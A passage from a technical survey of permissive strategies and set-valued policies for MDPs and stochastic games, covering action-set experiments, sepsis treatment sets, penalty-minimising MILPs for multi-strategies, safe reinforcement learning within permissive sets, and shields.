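The 2008 paper includes a noise test that the journal version omits. Milani Fard and Pineau added random errors to the rewards of their synthetic MDPs and counted how many state-action pairs entered or left the set. The set changed somewhat but not drastically, even when the errors were as large as the rewards. This does not show that the set still meets the 5% or 2% margin in the true model. They left model error to future work, and researchers studying uncertain transition probabilities took it up mainly from 2022.

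### Experiments with people

Trials with doctors would have been expensive, so Milani Fard and Pineau tested the idea with a game. Players had ten clicks to move through a schools edition of Wikipedia and reach pages that contained a target word. After each click, the system searched for the clicked word together with a keyword from the current page and opened one of the top eight results at random.

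The computer's model used 20 topics as states, which a topic-modelling program produced by sorting the pages. Each of the 20 actions was a group of 20 keywords. The transition probabilities came from 200,000 random moves. The experiment compared the computer playing alone, people playing alone, and people who saw the words from an ε-optimal set (ε = 0.1) highlighted. The players were workers recruited online, with 67 to 123 for each combination of word and condition.

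| Target word | Average hits, computer | People alone | People with hints | p-value, with and without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

People with hints scored higher than both the computer and unaided people on all four words. On the first three, they beat unaided people by 15% to 36%. On the fourth, the computer did clearly worse than people, and its hints made no significant difference.

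The evidence that action sets caused the improvement is weaker than it appears in the table. The experiment began with seven words, but three had too little data. A standard correction for testing the other four lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, and only the first word has a p-value below that. More importantly, no group was shown only the single optimal action as a hint, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of having several options from the benefit of any sensible hint. Players could also ignore the highlighting and click a word outside the set, in which case the worst-case guarantee no longer applied.

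A much larger experiment removed that last problem. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning tile at a time. A trained AI agent scored the burning tiles. After the scores were rescaled to range from 0 to 1, players could select only tiles that scored within ε of the best, so ε = 1 gave them a free choice. With ε around 0.1, the best setting, players scored about 30% better than with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI agent alone, although the agent was far better than unaided people.

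The results at the middle settings also show that choosing from a set can beat taking the AI's single best action, which the Wikipedia study could not establish. But Straitouri and colleagues chose ε by measuring how well people did at each value, and used the AI agent's scores without computing a worst case. Their result describes average players of this one game. It does not bound how badly a careless player would do by choosing the worst allowed tile every time.

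In an experiment described in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people who could select only one action, picked by an AI, decided faster and more accurately than people with two, four or six options, but felt less autonomous. If the AI's first choice is usually right and the person has little to add, offering a set is justified only if it makes people more willing to accept the system.

### Later set-valued policies in medicine

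Clinical researchers now mostly use the term "set-valued policies". Tang and colleagues removed the need for a known model. Their algorithm learns from recorded or simulated experience, like ordinary reinforcement learning, but it values each next state by the worst action it currently allows there. It allows an action in state s if the action's value under this worst-case assumption is at least (1 − ε)V*(s), where V* is learned in a separate run.

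If the process never returns to a state, they prove that exactly one action set satisfies this rule and that the algorithm converges to it. This set is not always the largest. The rule works backwards from the end, so it uses up the margin on late choices first. On a chain of five states with ε = 0.03, the algorithm's set allowed an average of 2 actions per state, while the MILP found a set that allowed 2.25.

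Loops can leave the rule with no solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, in which the agent in the second state can finish for a reward of 1 or step back to the first. If stepping back is blocked, doing it once and then finishing is worth 0.81, which is above the limit of 0.8, so the rule requires the action to be allowed. But the agent may then go back and forth forever and earn nothing, so the rule also requires the action to be blocked. Eventual goals caused the same difficulty in games without chance. The MILP avoids it by looking for the largest set that meets the margin, which leaves the action out.

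They then applied the algorithm to hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses, chosen every four hours, and the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. With ε = 0.05, half of the 750 patient states had more than one allowed action. They estimated the value of the set with two statistical methods, and the results were 8% and 3% below the value of the estimated optimum. Both estimates are for doctors who spread their choices over the allowed actions, so they do not measure the worst case.

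In some states, very high doses of both fluids and drugs appeared in the set as nearly equivalent to no treatment, a result that calls for caution. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would have been similar either way. The records may also obscure a real difference, since doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients. A survey table in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the evaluation of this work as retrospective only. Several clinicians interviewed for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI advice on sepsis, wanted rigorous evidence about patient outcomes before trusting such a system, most commonly suggesting a randomised trial.

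Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, build sets that are easier to evaluate from existing records. They allow the k treatments that doctors most often choose for similar patients. Estimates for a new policy depend on the patients whose actual treatment matched it, and there may be very few of these for policies from reinforcement learning. In their sepsis data, the estimates for four learned policies were based on the equivalent of 2 to 19 patients, compared with 629 for the three most common treatments. However, treatments are included because doctors commonly choose them, not because their value is near-optimal.

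*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses model error, which the papers of 2008 and 2011 left open. One of its methods computes a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. If the intervals are valid, the set contains an optimal treatment with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a simulation with four treatments, two of them equally good for some patients, a version based on a linear model returned exactly that pair for 81% of those patients. A version based on a random forest almost always included the best treatments, but it kept 2.6 of the four on average.

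This guarantee makes it likely that the set contains a good treatment but, unlike a soundness guarantee such as ε-optimality, does not exclude bad ones. With little data, the intervals are wide and the set grows to include treatments that may be poor. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore judge a set by what a doctor would probably pick from it, either at random or in line with past prescriptions, rather than by its worst treatment. Their method handles one treatment decision at a time, so several choices never have to share one margin.

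## 2014 and 2015: computing the least restrictive multi-strategy under a probabilistic requirement

Milani Fard and Pineau had computed action sets for MDPs with discounted rewards, but only for a few hundred state-action pairs. In 2014 Dräger and colleagues computed multi-strategies for the undiscounted requirements used in verification, and their software handled models with tens of thousands of states. A longer version with proofs followed in 2015. If an action fails at run time, the controller can switch immediately to any other working action the multi-strategy allows in the current state.

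Their models are stochastic games, in which the controller chooses the action in some states and the environment chooses in the others. An MDP is the special case in which the environment controls no states. In a game, a sound multi-strategy must also meet the requirement whatever the environment does.

### Static and dynamic penalties

As in the earlier games without chance, blocking an action carries a penalty. Dräger and colleagues add up the penalties in two ways:

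- The static penalty is the sum over all states of the model, with each state counted once. If every action has a penalty of 1, this is the number of blocked state-action pairs.
- The dynamic penalty is the expected total along a run, where the process incurs a state's penalty each time it visits that state. Compliant policies differ in how often they visit each state, so the definition takes the highest total that any compliant policy and any behaviour of the environment can produce.

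A sound multi-strategy is optimally permissive if no other sound multi-strategy has a lower penalty. Penalties are used only to rank multi-strategies, so a single value need not mean anything by itself.

In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, the two maximal multi-strategies each block one action, so both have a static penalty of 1. Their dynamic penalties differ because blocking a in s0 adds a penalty of 1 on every run, while blocking c in s1 adds it only on runs that reach s1, which have probability at most 0.6. The multi-strategy that allows a, b and d therefore has the lower dynamic penalty.

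### A robot with a limit on its moves

In the running example, a robot has to cross a square with four locations, from the northwest corner to the southeast. A second robot, which belongs to the environment, may get in its way.

- From the northwest the robot can go east or south. Going south always works. If the second robot impedes the move east, the attempt fails with probability 0.75 and the robot stays where it was.
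- From the northeast it can only go south, which takes it to its destination.
- From the southwest it can go east to its destination, but the move fails with probability 0.6 if the second robot impedes it. It can also go north, which takes it back to the start with probability 0.7. Otherwise it veers east, as if it had chosen that move.

The requirement limits the expected number of moves. The best policy is to go south and then east, which takes one move to reach the southwest and on average 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts from there, so 3.5 moves in total. Going east first takes four attempts on average and then one move south, so 5 in total. A robot that always goes south and then north reaches its destination only by veering, and needs about 15.17 moves on average.

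With a limit of 5, the robot can keep both choices in the northwest, but going north from the southwest must be blocked, which gives a static penalty of 1. With a limit of 16, nothing needs to be blocked, because even the worst policy stays within the limit. Neither result can be worked out from the best policy's value of 3.5 alone.

### Multi-strategies that draw the allowed set at random

A randomised multi-strategy draws the set of allowed actions at random each time the process enters a state. Suppose it allows both east and south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3, and only east with probability 0.2. A compliant policy goes south with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on how it chooses when both are allowed. The static penalty weights each action's penalty by the probability that the draw blocks it.

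For the robot with a limit of 5, Dräger and colleagues describe a randomised multi-strategy with a penalty of 0.7. In the southwest it allows only east with probability 0.7, and both east and north with probability 0.3. (Their paper misprints the set that contains only east. Co-author Ujma's 2015 thesis, *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime*, corrects the error.) The multi-strategy could allow north with a probability of about 0.33 and still meet the limit, which would reduce the penalty to 0.67.

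The same device helps in the MDP with the limit of 0.3. Suppose the multi-strategy allows a and b in s0, while in s1 it allows only d with probability 0.5 and both c and d otherwise. The worst compliant policy chooses a, and then c whenever it is allowed, so it reaches the bad state with probability 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3. The multi-strategy's static penalty is 0.5, compared with 1 for the best fixed list of actions. It also includes the policy that earns 1.3, which no sound fixed list contains.

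The guarantee now depends on the draw's probabilities being accurate, since the worst case leaves no margin. Randomised sets are also of limited use when an action fails. If east stops working in the southwest, 70% of draws leave the robot with no allowed action. It could draw again until north is allowed, but then it would always go north, which takes 15.17 moves in the worst case.

### Why the best multi-strategy is hard to find

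There are finitely many deterministic multi-strategies, so if any are sound, one of the sound ones has the lowest penalty. With randomised multi-strategies and static penalties, there may be no best one. Take again the loop in which the controller can stay or move to the goal, and require it to reach the goal with probability 1. A multi-strategy that blocks staying with probability 0.01 at each visit has a penalty of 0.01, and it is sound because staying is certain to be blocked eventually. Any smaller positive probability is also sound and gives a lower penalty, but a penalty of zero would mean never blocking, which is unsound.

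Dynamic penalties remove the advantage in this loop. With a blocking probability of 0.01, a policy can stay for 100 visits on average and incurs a penalty of 0.01 at each. The expected total is 1, the same as for blocking outright. Dräger and colleagues left open whether an optimal randomised multi-strategy always exists under dynamic penalties.

They prove that finding a multi-strategy with a penalty below a given bound is NP-hard by translating the Knapsack problem into it. The Knapsack problem is to decide whether some selection from a list of n items has total weight at most W and total value at least V. In the translation, the process first moves at random to one of n states, one for each item. There the controller can either wait or take an action that reaches the goal with a probability equal to the item's value (scaled to at most 1).

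If the multi-strategy allows waiting in a state, the controller might wait forever, so the state adds nothing to the guaranteed probability. Blocking waiting there incurs a penalty equal to the corresponding item's weight. Choosing where to block waiting therefore corresponds to choosing which items to pack, and a sound multi-strategy with penalty at most W exists for the threshold V/n exactly when the Knapsack problem has a solution.

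Randomised multi-strategies with static penalties could keep their penalty low here by blocking each wait very rarely, as in the loop. The proof for that case therefore gives each item a second action with a far higher penalty, which the multi-strategy has to block often unless it always blocks the first.

A proposed deterministic multi-strategy can be checked in polynomial time, because the controller's remaining choices and the environment's can all be treated as adversarial, which turns the game into an MDP. The problem for this class is therefore in NP, and so NP-complete. For randomised multi-strategies, the unknown probabilities are multiplied by the unknown values of later states, so the problem becomes whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution. This puts it in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

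A better bound than PSPACE would be hard to prove. Suppose the multi-strategy has to force the right action with probability p in one state and q in the next, and the requirement is pq ≥ x. The penalty p + q is lowest when both equal √x. By combining many such pairs, Dräger and colleagues encode the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether √x₁ + … + √xₙ is at most a given number y. Finding a better bound than PSPACE for that problem was a long-standing open problem when they wrote.

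### The mixed-integer program

To find a deterministic multi-strategy, the software uses a MILP similar to Milani Fard and Pineau's, again with a variable y for each action, 1 if allowed and 0 if blocked. For the MDP with the limit of 0.3, the whole program fits in a few lines. Here v0 and v1 are upper bounds on the probability of reaching the bad state from s0 and s1. The solver minimises the number of blocked actions, 4 − (y_a + y_b + y_c + y_d), subject to:

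- y_a + y_b ≥ 1 and y_c + y_d ≥ 1, so each state keeps an action;
- v1 ≥ 0.6 − (1 − y_c) and v1 ≥ 0.4 − (1 − y_d);
- v0 ≥ 0.6·v1 − (1 − y_a) and v0 ≥ 0.4·v1 − (1 − y_b);
- v0 ≤ 0.3.

If every y is 1, v1 must be at least 0.6 and v0 at least 0.36, which breaks the last constraint. Setting y_c to 0 turns the constraint for c into v1 ≥ −0.4, which is always true. Then v1 = 0.4 and v0 = 0.24 satisfy all the constraints, with only c blocked.

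Dräger and colleagues state their program for requirements of the opposite kind, where the expected reward must be at least some number. They scale the rewards so that no state's expected total reaches 1. For each action a in a controller state s, the value x(s) must satisfy

x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a, t) × x(t) + (1 − y(s, a)),

where r is the reward and δ(s, a, t) the probability that the action leads to t. For a blocked action the last term is 1, so the constraint has no effect. The environment's actions have the same constraint without that term, since the controller cannot block them. One more constraint requires the value of the initial state to reach the threshold.

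Like the naive check of lower bounds described earlier, these constraints alone allow false values in loops without reward. In the loop where staying earns nothing and leaving earns the whole reward, the constraint for staying is x ≤ x, which any value satisfies. Milani Fard and Pineau did not have this problem because they used discounting, which would make the constraint x ≤ γx and force x down to zero.

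The remedy resembles the distances that Chatterjee and colleagues later used in their certificates:

- A variable α for each state is 1 if the state's value is above zero. If it is 0, the value must be zero.
- In a state with α = 1, the program selects one possible next state for each allowed action, using variables called β.
- Every state has a rank γ between 0 and 1 (not the discount factor). If the action earns no reward, the selected next state must have a lower rank.

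In the loop, staying leads only back to the same state, which cannot have a lower rank than itself, so the solver has to block staying or set the state's value to zero. If it sets the value to zero, the constraints also make it allow every action there, since the requirement no longer depends on that state.

The objective is the static penalty minus the expected reward from the initial state. The reward is meant only to break ties between multi-strategies with equal penalties, so Dräger and colleagues scale every penalty to at least 1, above any possible reward. This is enough if penalties are whole numbers. But if blocking one action has a penalty of 1 and blocking another has a penalty of 1.3, the reward term can exceed the difference of 0.3, and the solver may return the multi-strategy with the higher penalty.

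Dynamic penalties need another set of variables for the expected penalty from each state, with constraints like those for the values. The dynamic penalty may be infinite if the process can keep returning forever to a state with a blocked action. To switch off the constraint for a blocked action, the program now subtracts a constant larger than any finite penalty. The constant given in the proof can be far too large for floating-point solvers to handle reliably. With 50 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and penalties of at most 1 per state, it is about 5 × 10^51. A smaller constant still gives a sound multi-strategy, but perhaps not the most permissive one.

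### Approximating randomised multi-strategies

Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities of a randomised multi-strategy to multiples of 1/M and translate the problem back into a deterministic one. They do this because optimising over the probabilities directly would require multiplying two unknowns, which a linear program does not allow.

In each state, randomizing over two sets of actions is enough to get the lowest penalty for a given reward, even though a state with ten actions has 1,023 non-empty sets. Each set corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its worst-case reward and its penalty. Choosing randomly among sets gives a weighted average of their points, and these averages fill a polygon. The lowest penalty lies on an edge of the polygon, so mixing the two sets at the ends of that edge achieves it. For static penalties, the two sets can be chosen so that one contains the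 other.

The translation then splits each controller state into a few new states, which the process enters with fixed probabilities. For M = 50 there are six, with probabilities 25/50, 13/50, 6/50, 3/50, 2/50 and 1/50. In each, a deterministic multi-strategy chooses one of the two sets. To allow only east with probability 0.7, as in the robot example, it chooses that set in the states with probabilities 25/50, 6/50, 3/50 and 1/50, which add up to 35/50. Every multiple of 1/50 from 0 to 1 can be made by adding some of the six probabilities.

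With a fine enough grid, the penalty can be made as close to the best as desired. For static penalties, an error of at most ε needs M equal to the sum of all penalties divided by ε, rounded up. The robot has five actions with a penalty of 1, so an error of 0.1 needs M = 50. Rounding preserves soundness if it always raises the probability of the smaller set, because this only removes policies.

### Case studies and computing times

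Dräger and colleagues added the method to PRISM-games, a program for analysing stochastic games, and tried it on six kinds of model. The table gives the largest version of each, with the times for Gurobi, the faster of the two commercial solvers they used.

| Model | States | Requirement | Time for one policy | Time for a multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents forming teams | 96,666 | complete a task with probability at least 0.9999 | 0.8 s | 3.8 s |
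| Household on a local power grid | 62,245 | depart from the sharing protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 5.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Services in a cloud | 34,953 | run on preferred machines with probability at least 0.999 | 0.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Android stock-price app | 23,137 | keep the expected response time within a limit | 0.9 s | 47.6 s |
| Investor in a hostile market | 21,593 | earn at least 90% of the best guaranteed profit | 2.2 s | 209 s |
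| Sensor network | 1,240 | agree on a choice with probability at least 0.9999 | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |

In these results, the method takes between 3 and 95 times as long as computing a single policy, though the 2014 paper called it "slightly more costly". It also scales worse on some models: when the investor model doubled from 10,868 states, the time for one policy rose from 0.9 to 2.2 seconds, and the time for a multi-strategy rose from 12 to 209 seconds. Ujma explains that choosing the best action in each state gives the best policy overall, whereas a multi-strategy may have to exclude an action in one state to allow another elsewhere.

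The number of states alone doesn't predict the solving time well. Each controller action adds a binary variable, and these variables take the most time to solve. Actions with no penalty can make the problem easier, because the program needs to allow at most one of them in each state. With this shortcut, any action that might serve as a fallback needs a positive penalty, or the solver will discard it.

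The multi-strategies for the investor leave the most freedom. In both versions of the model, the solver had to block only one action in the whole game. The investor must buy shares at once but can then act freely and still make 90% of the best guaranteed profit, even though the market can bar purchases from time to time. In the household model, lowering the permitted probability of departing from the protocol from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the static penalty from 52 to 186.

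The cloud model used dynamic penalties of 1 for each blocked deployment on a preferred machine. The expected penalty was at most 0.01, so the multi-strategy restricted the controller only on rare runs.

Randomised multi-strategies brought smaller gains and took more computation. The translation roughly tripled the number of states, and the solver finished within five minutes only on a model with 49 states, where the penalty fell from 1.01 to 0.90. Among the unfinished cases, the penalty for team forming fell from 264 to 263.95. The sensor network improved most, from 2 to 0.38 with M = 100, but with M = 200 the solver reached only 1.9 before time ran out.

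An unfinished search is still useful, because solvers produce successively better solutions, each of which is a sound multi-strategy. Ujma observed that the solver often found a good one quickly and then spent a very long time trying to prove that nothing better existed.

CPLEX, the other solver, returned a sub-optimal multi-strategy and reported it as optimal. The team saw no such error with Gurobi. An engineer can recheck that a multi-strategy is sound with the usual worst-case computation, but no similarly quick check shows that it is the most permissive, so a user may give up flexibility without noticing.

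Ujma also tested the Android app on a phone, with real failures. The app used four sources of stock prices, which answered in 100, 200, 600 and 700 milliseconds. It updated its prices every five seconds for five minutes, and every 30 seconds the source in use failed for ten seconds. One controller followed a single policy and picked a random source when its own failed. The other followed a multi-strategy and switched to another source that the multi-strategy allowed. Computing the multi-strategy had taken seconds for a model of 3,841 states.

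The 60 updates took 111.13 seconds with the single policy and 88.03 with the multi-strategy, about a fifth less. This was one run, and a random fallback is a weak baseline. A controller that tried the next fastest source would probably have done as well as the multi-strategy. The test therefore shows that the method works on a real device, but not that the certified set outperforms an obvious backup rule.

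### What a penalty says about surviving a fault

The robot example shows a weakness of counting blocked actions. With the limit of 5, the multi-strategy that blocks north ties with one that blocks south at the start and allows both north and east in the southwest. Under the second, the robot always goes east first and never reaches the southwest, so its extra choice there is worthless. Both multi-strategies block one action and have a worst case of 5 moves, so the program's tie-breaker cannot separate them.

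Suppose that each action in each state is unavailable for the whole run with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that the robot knows which actions are unavailable. If the multi-strategy blocks south, the robot has only one route and needs both of its moves, so it completes the trip with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the multi-strategy blocks north, the robot has two separate routes, each of which fails with probability 0.19, so at least one works with probability 1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96. A solver that minimises static penalties could return either multi-strategy.

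Dynamic penalties favour blocking north, which is the better choice here. Blocking south adds a penalty of 1 at each visit to the start, for a total of up to 4 on average, while blocking north adds at most 2.5. Dynamic penalties reflect how often the controller meets a restriction, but they are calculated for the worst compliant policy, which may not be the one in use.

Static and dynamic penalties do not measure how much blocking an action matters. Suppose every run passes through two states, each with three actions. One multi-strategy allows all three actions in one state and a single action in the other, while another allows two in each. Both block two actions, and both have a static and a dynamic penalty of 2. If each action fails independently with probability 0.1, the controller gets stuck about 10% of the time with the first multi-strategy and about 2% with the second. Blocking the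 last spare action raises this risk much more than blocking one of several, but either adds the same amount to the penalty. If the actions share a cause of failure, such as a network connection, even many alternatives may offer little protection.

A multi-strategy that offers no choice can have a lower dynamic penalty than one that offers some. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, the controller must reach a goal with probability at least 0.5 by choosing the right action in two successive states. Blocking a wrong action adds 1 to the penalty, and blocking a right one adds nothing. One randomised multi-strategy offers a choice in each state about 29% of the time and has a penalty of about 1.41. Another allows only the right action in the first state half the time and only the wrong one otherwise, and always forces the right action in the second. It never offers a choice, but its penalty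 is only 1 because the process often ends before it reaches the second state.

Simple counts are still common, as in the 2025 program of Huynh and colleagues for MDPs with uncertain probabilities. Baier and colleagues, in a related linear program, suggest counting flexibility only in designated states where the controller needs it most. This would at least leave choices in states that hardly matter out of the count.

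The MILP requires at least one allowed action in every state, and it could also guarantee a fallback in the important states by requiring at least two there. The solver would then either find such a multi-strategy or prove that none exists. For the robot, it would prove that a limit of 5 moves rules out having a spare action in both the northwest and the southwest. The engineer would have to raise the limit to about 15.2 moves to have a spare in both places.

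## 2015 to 2020: permissive sets as limits on what a learning agent may try

Dräger and colleagues left actions open so that a controller could cope with failures. From 2015, researchers also used permissive strategies to keep learning agents safe. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't know the rewards or costs of its actions at first, and learns them by trying the actions. Letting it try every action is too dangerous if some can cause a collision, but an agent restricted to a single safe policy has nothing to learn. Researchers therefore compute a sound multi-strategy first and let the agent try any action it allows. The agent then meets the specification no matter how its behaviour changes during training.

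### Learning inside a winning multi-strategy

Wen and colleagues applied this idea to games without chance. Their specification contains fixed rules, such as never jumping a red light. The reward represents preferences the designer doesn't know in advance, such as a human operator's. The method computes a winning multi-strategy, deletes every move the multi-strategy blocks, and runs a learning algorithm called maximin-Q on the remaining game. The algorithm estimates the discounted reward of each move, assuming the worst possible response from the environment.

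If the specification only restricts the starting position and each step, a largest winning multi-strategy exists. It contains every winning policy, so the agent learns the best one. In one test, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid had to avoid another robot and earned a hidden reward of 1 whenever the two stood diagonally to each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that needs k steps to reach such a position can earn at most 10 × 0.9^k. The learned values matched this bound exactly.

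Goals that require something to happen eventually are harder, because no largest permissive set exists and the agent can only find the best policy in the set it has. In another test on a 3 × 3 grid, the robot also had to keep returning to one of two corners forever. Wen and colleagues compared a memoryless multi-strategy with several that used a counter to limit the number of moves between visits.

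| Multi-strategy | Best reward learned (at most 10) | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| memoryless | 5.74 | 10 s |
| counter limit 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| counter limit 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| counter limit 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

A set that is too small can therefore make the agent lose over 40% of the achievable reward. The benefit of enlarging the set shrinks quickly, though. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 added 4% to the reward and took more than six times as long.

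### The robot and the janitor

Junges and colleagues brought the idea to MDPs. In their main example, a robot crosses a grid to the opposite corner while a janitor moves at random. The specification limits the probability of a collision to 0.1. Each move uses fuel, and the robot learns how much fuel a surface requires only by driving on it. The model includes all the transition probabilities, but only lower and upper bounds on the fuel use. If the fuel use had been known, the algorithm of Etessami and colleagues could have found the best safe policy directly.

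They call a permissive strategy safe if it is sound, and maximal if no policy outside it meets the specification. A maximal set contains every safe policy but may also contain unsafe ones. Ideally, the agent would learn in a set that is both safe and maximal, because that set would always include the best safe policy. In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, the only maximal multi-strategy allows all four actions, and it is unsafe.

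The chain of decisions described earlier shows why listing the forbidden combinations is not a practical alternative. For n decisions, the proof sets the limit at 0.5^(n/2+1). Suppose the agent uses the action that is certain to move it towards the bad state at n/2 decisions. Each of the other decisions moves it there with probability at least one half, so the total is at least 0.5^(n/2), which is over the limit. With one use fewer, it can stay exactly at the limit. Every choice of n/2 decisions is therefore a minimal conflict set, and there are at least 2^(n/2) of them. (The paper's definition calls a set conflicting if some policy that uses it is unsafe, but the proof needs every such policy to be unsafe.)

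Junges and colleagues take this as a strong sign that no exact representation is feasible. The example alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the whole list can be replaced by one short rule that the agent must use the certain action fewer than n/2 times. But a simple count would not work if each decision added a different amount of risk.

### Finding a safe set with a solver

Junges and colleagues therefore compute one safe set after another. They use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. Each state-action pair has a variable y(s, a), which is true if the set allows the action. Each state has a number p(s) between 0 and 1, which is an upper bound on the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state from there. The constraints are:

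- p is at most the safety limit in the initial state;
- at least one y(s, a) is true in every state;
- p(s) = 1 in every bad state;
- if y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) × p(s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′.

This is close to the MILP of Dräger and colleagues, but an "if" replaces the large constant that switches off the constraint for a blocked action. The ranks are unnecessary here because the specification sets an upper limit, and loops cannot make an upper bound too low.

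A further constraint excludes a policy that the agent has already learned by requiring the next set to block at least one of the actions that policy uses. Junges and colleagues chose an SMT solver because it can add such a constraint without restarting. Their solver, Z3, could not yet maximise the number of allowed actions, so their prototype instead adds actions to a safe set until no more can be added.

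### The learning loop

The method starts by setting every unknown cost to its lower bound. It then repeats these steps:

1. The solver finds a safe set that contains none of the policies excluded so far.
2. The agent explores within this set using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. Its initial estimates are too optimistic, which encourages it to try new actions. This step produces the cheapest policy in the set and the true costs of the actions tried.
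3. A separate calculation finds the lowest expected cost of any policy in the whole MDP, safe or not. It uses true costs where the agent has learned them and lower bounds elsewhere, so no safe policy can cost less.
4. The method excludes the learned policy and returns to the first step.

The loop can stop early once a policy meets a required cost limit, but that policy may not be optimal. The best policy found so far is globally optimal if its cost equals the lower bound from step 3, since no safe policy can have a lower cost. It is also globally optimal if the solver finds no further safe set, because the loop has then covered every safe policy, though this may take exponentially many rounds.

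"Optimal" here means optimal among deterministic memoryless policies. A randomised policy may do better, as the one that earned 1.3 in the earlier example did. Including such policies would require the solver to handle products of unknowns, as with randomised multi-strategies.

The prototype's results, with all times covering only the computation of the sets, were as follows.

| Model | States | Lowest safe cost | Bounds after one set | Bounds after the last set reported |
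|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and janitor | 625 | 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 (813 s) | 84 to 88.6 (2 sets, 2,578 s) |
| Machine following a line | 455 | 716.0 | 715.4 to 717.1 (41 s) | 715.9 to 716.5 (13 sets, 306 s) |
| Longer line | 625 | 966.0 | 964.8 to 968.2 (304 s) | 965.6 to 966.7 (8 sets, 738 s) |
| Explorer with radio contact | 823 | 54.5 | 0.3 to 113.3 (5 s) | 0.3 to 57.3 (3 sets, 105 s) |
| Explorer on a larger grid | 1,495 | 72.9 | 0.42 to 163.1 (15 s) | 0.42 to 78.2 (7 sets, 1,319 s) |

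The upper bound is the cost of the best safe policy found so far. In the janitor model, the first set already contained the best safe policy, but the lower bound stayed at 84, so the loop could not prove that the policy was optimal. In general, the test cannot prove optimality when some unsafe policy has a lower cost than every safe one, because the two bounds never meet.

The explorer is the worst case because it can save nearly all its energy by never using its radio, which is unsafe. In slides on the method, Junges and colleagues suggest computing the lower bound with multi-objective model checking, which would account for the safety limit.

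The experiments also showed a problem with counting allowed actions. Sets with high counts often confined the agent to a small part of the model, because the solver can freely allow every action in states the agent never reaches. The slides illustrate this with a mouse that may do anything except reach the cheese. Constraints that kept the goal reachable slowed the solver drastically.

The safety limit also applies to each run separately, but learning takes many runs. If the robot has a 10% chance of a collision on every run, it has only about a 12% chance of completing twenty runs without a collision. Training a physical robot would therefore require a limit much lower than 0.1.

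### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts the safe set into a separate component called a shield, which blocks disallowed actions while the agent runs. The methods of Wen and colleagues and of Junges and colleagues require a detailed model of everything the agent does, but a shield requires only the safety rules and a coarse model of the environment that includes everything that can really happen. The agent can therefore be a large neural network whose workings nobody has analysed.

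The shield is the largest solution of a safety game, so it blocks an action only if some behaviour of the coarse model could force a violation after that action.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres flow in before the agent can close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

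A shield can act before the agent's choice, by listing the allowed actions, or afterwards, by replacing a bad choice. If it replaces the choice, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from this, for example by penalising the blocked action or crediting it with the reward of its replacement. Neither option guarantees that the agent will avoid the action later, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The usual proofs that learning converges still apply if the agent can observe the shield's state and the replacement rule never changes, because learning then takes place in an ordinary MDP.

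Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not change the score. In one grid world, the only agent to find the shortest path gave the shield three ranked actions and was not penalized for blocked ones.

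### Shields that accept some risk

These shields treat any chance of failure as unacceptable, and in many models no policy is completely safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a paper published in its final form in 2020, compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available. An action's risk is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows action a if

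δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. At least one action always passes. If the safest action carries no risk at all, however, every risky action fails the test unless δ is 0.

Jansen and colleagues tried the method on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from small mazes and looked ten steps ahead. Since the dots don't affect the risk, the shield's model can leave them out, which reduces it from roughly 10^50 states to 10^12 in one maze. The table gives the share of games won during 300 training games.

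| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 584 s |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 1,072 s |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 3,681 s |
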